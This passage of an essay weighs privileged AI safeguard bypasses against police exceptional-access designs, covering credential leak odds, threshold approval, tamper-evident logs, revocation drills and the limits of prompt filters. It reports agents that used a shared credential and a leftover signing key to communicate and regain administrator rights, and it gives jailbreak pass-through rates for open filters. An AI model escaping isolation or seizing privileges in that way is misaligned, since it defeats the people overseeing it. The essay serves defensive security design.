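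The signatories also doubted that internal rules would prevent misuse. They cited the case of a former US police officer who discovered that 104 officers from 18 agencies had looked at her driving licence record 425 times.

### Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer's public record

In 2021, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, tried to make secret misuse mathematically impossible. They considered crumple zones elegant in theory, but expected police to reject the cost and thought the puzzles did little to reveal misuse. In their own design, police cannot decrypt a message until they have left a public trace:

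1. Before the system starts, its designers fix public rules, such as a maximum number of people whom police may target.
2. Police ask a judge to approve a warrant.
3. Police activate the warrant by posting two things on a public ledger, a record that anyone can read and nobody can erase. One is a proof that the warrant obeys the rules. The other is some limited information about it.
4. Each sender's app encrypts a message once for the recipient and once for police. The police copy opens only if an active warrant covers that message.

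For a warrant w and a message m, the condition for access is

judge approves w, and p(w) = 1, and t(w) is public, and θ(w, m) = 1

Here p tests whether the warrant follows the fixed rules, t selects the information that police must publish, and θ tests whether the warrant covers the message. Kaptchuk explains in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* that the mathematics should make the master key unusable unless the warrant passes both tests and the police have published the required information.

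The design greatly lowers the risk that someone steals a key and uses it unnoticed. The ledger contains no secrets, so a thief gains nothing by breaking into it. But a judge and police could still collude on an improper warrant, and the public trace would help only if somebody read it and objected. Green and colleagues stress that resisting abuse is different from making it impossible.

Another serious practical limit is that this version opens only messages sent after police activate the warrant, while police often want to know what a suspect wrote before a crime. Green and colleagues designed a second version for old messages, but it needs a cryptographic tool that is unlikely to exist in its general form. They proved that any such system would need some version of that tool, and they suggest that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse.

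Monteiro argues that the debate has reduced privacy to security, and that even a perfectly secure system would be imposed on everyone, including people under no suspicion. A developer that hosts an AI model can avoid imposing a bypass on everyone by granting an exception to one account and leaving the safeguards on all others unchanged.

### How likely a leak is

AI developers face a different problem when they grant exceptions to many accounts. As an invented example, suppose a developer gives 500 organisations a credential for a model with weaker safeguards, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing it in a year. The chance of at least one loss is

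1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

The developer should expect about five losses a year. Now suppose that every privileged request needs approval from two people in the same organisation, each with their own credential. If a thief has a 1% chance of obtaining each approval and the two are independent, the chance of obtaining both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 500 organisations is

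1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 5%

Nearly all of this improvement depends on the approvals being independent. If both people log in through the same company system, a thief who takes over that system has both approvals, and the chance returns to 99%. A partial link does a lot of damage too. Let p be the chance of losing one approval and β the share of losses that expose both at once. The chance of losing both is then roughly

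βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 1% and β is only 10%, each organisation has about a 0.108% chance of a double loss, and the chance of at least one among the 500 organisations rises from 5% to 42%.

A shared contractor can also link the organisations. Suppose one contractor manages the logins for all 500 and has a 1% chance a year of being hacked. The chance that anything leaks rises only from about 5% to 6%. But a thief who hacks the contractor gets into all 500, so the expected number of compromised organisations rises about a hundredfold, from 0.05 a year to 5.

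Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had given many research jobs the same credential for an internal software service. Agents that it meant to keep apart used the service to communicate and gain administrator rights. In early July, OpenAI stopped giving new jobs the shared credential. It later concluded that every security goal needs several independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once.

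### Protections for an AI bypass

A hosted model is in one way easier to protect than an encrypted phone or chat, because every request goes through the developer's servers, where ordinary code can enforce conditions that Green and colleagues needed advanced cryptography to impose. But everyone has to trust whoever controls the servers.

#### Narrow scope

Savage's authorisation opens one phone, and an AI credential can be similarly limited. A developer could let a security firm request exploits for one client's software, for the length of that contract, while leaving the biology safeguards on. That credential would be much less useful to a thief. Anthropic's workspaces and OpenAI's tiers already narrow access to some extent, but both companies rely largely on customers' promises about whose systems they are testing. Very narrow grants also mean more applications and more delay, which could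 lead customers to ask for a broad grant just in case.

#### Short-lived credentials tied to hardware

If a credential lasts T days and a thief copies it at a random moment, it will work for T/2 more days on average. That is three and a half days for the seven-day keys Anthropic has issued to some members of its programme, and half an hour for a one-hour credential. The misuse of stolen keys in the Storm-2139 case lasted more than seven weeks.

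Short-lived credentials don't help much if the thief remains inside the customer's network, because the customer's system will keep issuing new ones. Hardware keys have a similar weakness, because malware on the customer's computer can wait until the user logs in and then send requests from there.

#### Threshold approval

Threshold approval requires at least k of n key holders to agree before an action goes through. A well-chosen threshold can be both safer and more convenient than a single approver, although the usual objection is that threshold approval slows work down. In the figures below, each approver is assumed, independently of the others, to have a 1% chance of being compromised in a year and to be available 90% of the time.

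| Approvals needed | Chance in a year that a thief can get enough | Chance that enough approvers are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | About 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 59% |

Requiring approval from three of five people does better in both columns than requiring it from two of two, because the spare approvers can cover for absent colleagues. For an emergency stop, a developer could instead let any one of several people halt a model and require three to start it again.

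Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights. This protects against a thief or a rogue engineer, but not against an executive who controls both approvers. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler tried to solve this problem for police access to phones by dividing approval among custodians such as courts, companies, nonprofits and universities, none of which can unlock a phone. Under their design, police must also find several randomly chosen phone owners, whose devices have to approve the request. An AI developer would not need to go that far, but it could require one of the approvals for its most dangerous model to come from someone outside the company.

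Threshold approval also depends on approvers reading each request. Users of coding agents accept nearly every permission prompt, and an approver who sees a hundred requests a day would probably do the same. Threshold approval is therefore best kept for rare decisions, such as copying a model's weights or opening a new account that runs without classifiers, with automatic review for routine actions.

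#### Logs the holder cannot edit

A customer or employee who can delete the record of a request can hide misuse of the bypass. A developer can prevent this by saving the record on a separate system before the model answers, and refusing to run the model if the save fails. This follows the central idea of Green and colleagues, that nobody should be able to gain access without leaving a trace.

The developer's own administrators might still alter the log. To make such edits detectable, the developer could send an outsider a daily fingerprint of the log, a short number computed from the whole file. Any later edit would change the fingerprint, and the outsider would not need to see customers' conversations. The fingerprint can't reveal a request that never entered the log, for example because someone ran a copy of the model on another machine. Microsoft and Anthropic also exempt some customers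 from data storage, which conflicts with keeping a full log. A developer could record only who used the bypass, when and how often, but it would then know very little about what they did.

#### Limits nobody can lift

Green and colleagues wanted rules that even a judge and the police acting together could not exceed. Anthropic has a modest equivalent, as it blocks some requests, such as those for ransomware, for every member of its programme. Limiting the number of privileged requests would also help. If a credential allows at most r requests a day and the developer takes T days to cancel it, a thief gets no more than r × T answers. With 50 requests a day and seven days, the maximum is 350. Such a limit protects least against requests about weapons, where one good answer may be too many, so blocking those outright makes more sense.

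No limit on a hosted model is permanent, because its developer can change the code or retrain the model. At most, the developer can make such changes slow and visible, for instance by requiring outside approval and public notice.

#### Rehearsed revocation

Cancelling a credential for a hosted model is easy only if the developer knows everything that depends on it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff had reported by July 23 shutting down all work with the family of research models responsible. On July 29 they found another version from that family and shut it down too.

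A thief may also have stolen a signing key, which can be used to make new credentials. On July 19, agents running another internal OpenAI model recovered a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. If a signing key is stolen, the developer has to replace it and every credential made with it.

A rehearsal would expose some of these problems before an emergency. The developer could cancel a test credential without warning its staff, measure how long each server takes to reject it, and look for copies of the model that keep running. Customers could also practise changing their keys, because a company whose product fails when its key changes has a reason to delay reporting a theft.

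Revocation can also be public. *Seldom* (2024), which proposes an anonymity network that can reveal selected users' identities, requires that police who abuse their access lose it and that users can see this happen. AI developers could likewise publish how many customers have lost a privileged bypass and why, without naming them.

#### Outside auditors

Someone has to check that the other protections work, and a developer's own staff may be reluctant to report their employer's failures. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given access much like an employee's to six staff of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This arrangement is stronger than the one METR had that summer with OpenAI, which set narrow limits on the investigation.

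Auditors still depend on the developer's cooperation, and Anthropic chose to give them access. They also increase the number of people with sensitive access, so the developer should hold them to the same rules on credentials and logs as its staff.

### The option of having no bypass

The simplest protection is not to build a bypass. This removes the risk of a leaked customer credential, and it makes sense for abilities that very few honest people need. But it has drawbacks, and some of the danger moves elsewhere.

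In the dispute over encryption, for example, police without built-in access bought tools that break into phones through software flaws. Monteiro cites a finding that more than 2,000 US agencies have acquired one, including every state police force. These tools leak as well. In 2017 intruders took 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite, a leading supplier, and extortionists reportedly obtained source code from its competitor Grayshift. Levy and Robinson warned that if governments relied only on hacking, they would have to keep flaws secret instead of getting them fixed, and would encourage a "shady marketplace" in them.

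Many critics of exceptional access still prefer police hacking, because it uses flaws that already exist instead of adding new ones for everyone. Monteiro points out that police hacking may not always be the better option for users. A law that required Savage's design but banned police from buying hacking tools might leave phones more secure overall, if the market for secret flaws shrank enough. Monteiro does not claim that this would happen, and nobody can reliably measure the effect.

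Defenders who cannot get an exception can use open-weight models instead, which Hugging Face did during the attack on its systems. The hosted model's developer then cannot monitor their work or cut off the dishonest ones. The defenders may also get a weaker model, while attackers who steal access or find a jailbreak use the stronger one. Refusing exceptions is therefore least harmful where open-weight models are already good enough for defence. When a hosted model is far ahead, refusing does the most harm, but so would a leaked bypass.

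A developer can respond by starting with a few holders and adding more as open-weight models catch up. In the invented example above, going from 500 organisations to 20 would lower the yearly chance of a lost credential from 99% to about 18%, even with a single approval. The organisations left out would have to wait, and a developer would probably choose large companies first.

Bypasses for testing are harder to give up, because a developer that doesn't know a model's full abilities might release it with safeguards that are too weak, or block harmless work. The incidents of July 2026 strongly support isolating these tests better and keeping any safeguards that don't interfere with the measurement, but they give little reason to end the tests.

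A developer could reasonably refuse to give any customer a bypass and still test its models internally. That would leave far fewer credentials to protect, though insiders and the tests themselves would remain a danger.

### Filters that cannot be perfect

A policy of no exceptions also relies entirely on the ordinary safeguards, which have limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof depends on standard assumptions in cryptography. Most filters are much smaller than the models they protect, because a filter as large as the model would add a lot of cost and delay to every request.

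Ball and colleagues proved a similar limit for filters that check answers. It applies even to a filter with more computing power than the model, but only when harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients, which is much harder to identify as harmful than a recipe for a bomb.

The theorem reported in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* proves that there are models filters cannot protect, though the article presents the result as applying to any system that relies on filters. The researchers constructed those models for the proof, so a particular commercial model may not be one of them. The theorem also concerns only filters that have no access to the model's internals. The first stage of Anthropic's cyber classifier reads the model's internal activations,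 so the theorem does not directly cover it, but this does not mean that the classifier works.

The researchers also ran a small experiment with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, two open filters and three models altered to answer harmful questions. Based on their figures, 20–23% of the prompts got past both the prompt check and the answer check of Llama Guard 2, and 66–71% got past both checks of ShieldGemma. Both are small filters from 2024, and the best commercial ones are probably much better.

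Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to a model's internals, such as its weights. This would let auditors look for dangers that no outside filter can detect. But an auditor with a copy of the weights could run the model without its filters, so this access would be another privileged bypass. It would be safer if auditors worked only on the developer's servers.

Since filters are imperfect, the risk of a bypass is the harm it adds to what attackers could already do. Let j be the chance that an attacker gets a certain kind of help through a jailbreak, and b the chance of getting the same help through a stolen bypass. If the two are independent, the bypass adds

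b × (1 − j)

Suppose b is 5%. With a weak filter that attackers beat half the time, the bypass adds 2.5 percentage points to a 50% risk. With a strong filter that they beat 1% of the time, it adds almost 5 points and accounts for more than four-fifths of the total risk. Jailbreaks also tend to give poorer answers, so j may be low for the most demanding tasks even when many prompts get through. A developer that improves its filters therefore has to tighten control of its bypasses at the same time, or attackers will have good reason to look for credentials instead of jailbreaks.
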